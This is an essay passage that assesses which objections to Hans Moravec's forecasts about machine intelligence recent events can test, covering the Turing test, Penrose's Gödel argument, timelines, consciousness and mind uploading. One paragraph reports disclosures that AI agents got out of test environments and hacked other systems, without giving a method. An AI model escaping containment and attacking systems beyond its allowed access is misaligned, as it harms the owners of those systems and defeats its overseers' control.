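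Critics who held that machines would never show such abilities have been wrong about a lot. Brown and Duguid's five-year-old no longer outdoes computers in language, and no program on sale today resembles Holt's example, which prescribes penicillin for a bicycle. Penrose had guessed that no computer of the present kind would properly pass Turing's test in the foreseeable future. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the program as the human 73 per cent of the time. Penrose might say that five minutes isn't a proper test, but it would be harder to dismiss new mathematics produced by a computer, because he had thought mathematics was where human insight was most clearly beyond any computer.

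The theorems computers have proved don't refute Penrose's argument from Gödel. He claimed that human mathematicians can do something no fixed set of rules can, and proving a finite number of theorems, however hard, can't disprove that. But the results do remove a reason for believing him, because if mathematical discovery needed physics that computers can't imitate, it would be strange for computers to be so good at it.

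### Which objections events can test

The timing objection is the easiest to test, but it isn't settled yet. "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. If that happens, Moravec's date of 2028 will have been more accurate than the later one he replaced it with, and critics who spoke of centuries will have been badly wrong.

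But this is a forecast, and other researchers read the same progress differently. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily verified results and its abilities on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable check for a business plan or the running of a kitchen. Moravec's forecast of human equivalence also covers physical work, so a system that outperforms every mathematician but can't unload a dishwasher would fulfill only half of it.

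Events can also test part of the danger objection. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents show that machines can escape control on a small scale, which Moravec's critics could only imagine. They don't show that anything like Walker's deletion of humanity will follow. Many more years without a catastrophe wouldn't rule it out either, because Moravec's "wild" machines don't exist yet.

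No experiment of this kind can settle the consciousness objection. Today's programs can discuss their feelings fluently because they learned from the writing of people who had feelings, so what they say is weak evidence either way. Lovejoy worried in 1990 that engineers might never find out whether their machines felt anything, and that worry is more pressing now that some machines talk so much like people.

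Nobody has downloaded a human mind, and it isn't clear that doing so would answer the objection that the person wouldn't survive the process, because, as Filiss argued against Merkle, a program's claim to be the patient isn't evidence that it is.

The objection that Moravec's future is undesirable depends partly on what happens, such as whether people without work find something else worth doing. But Killheffer wanted human beings to reach the stars, while Moravec was content to send his mind children, so a successful voyage by the robots would give neither man a reason to change his view.
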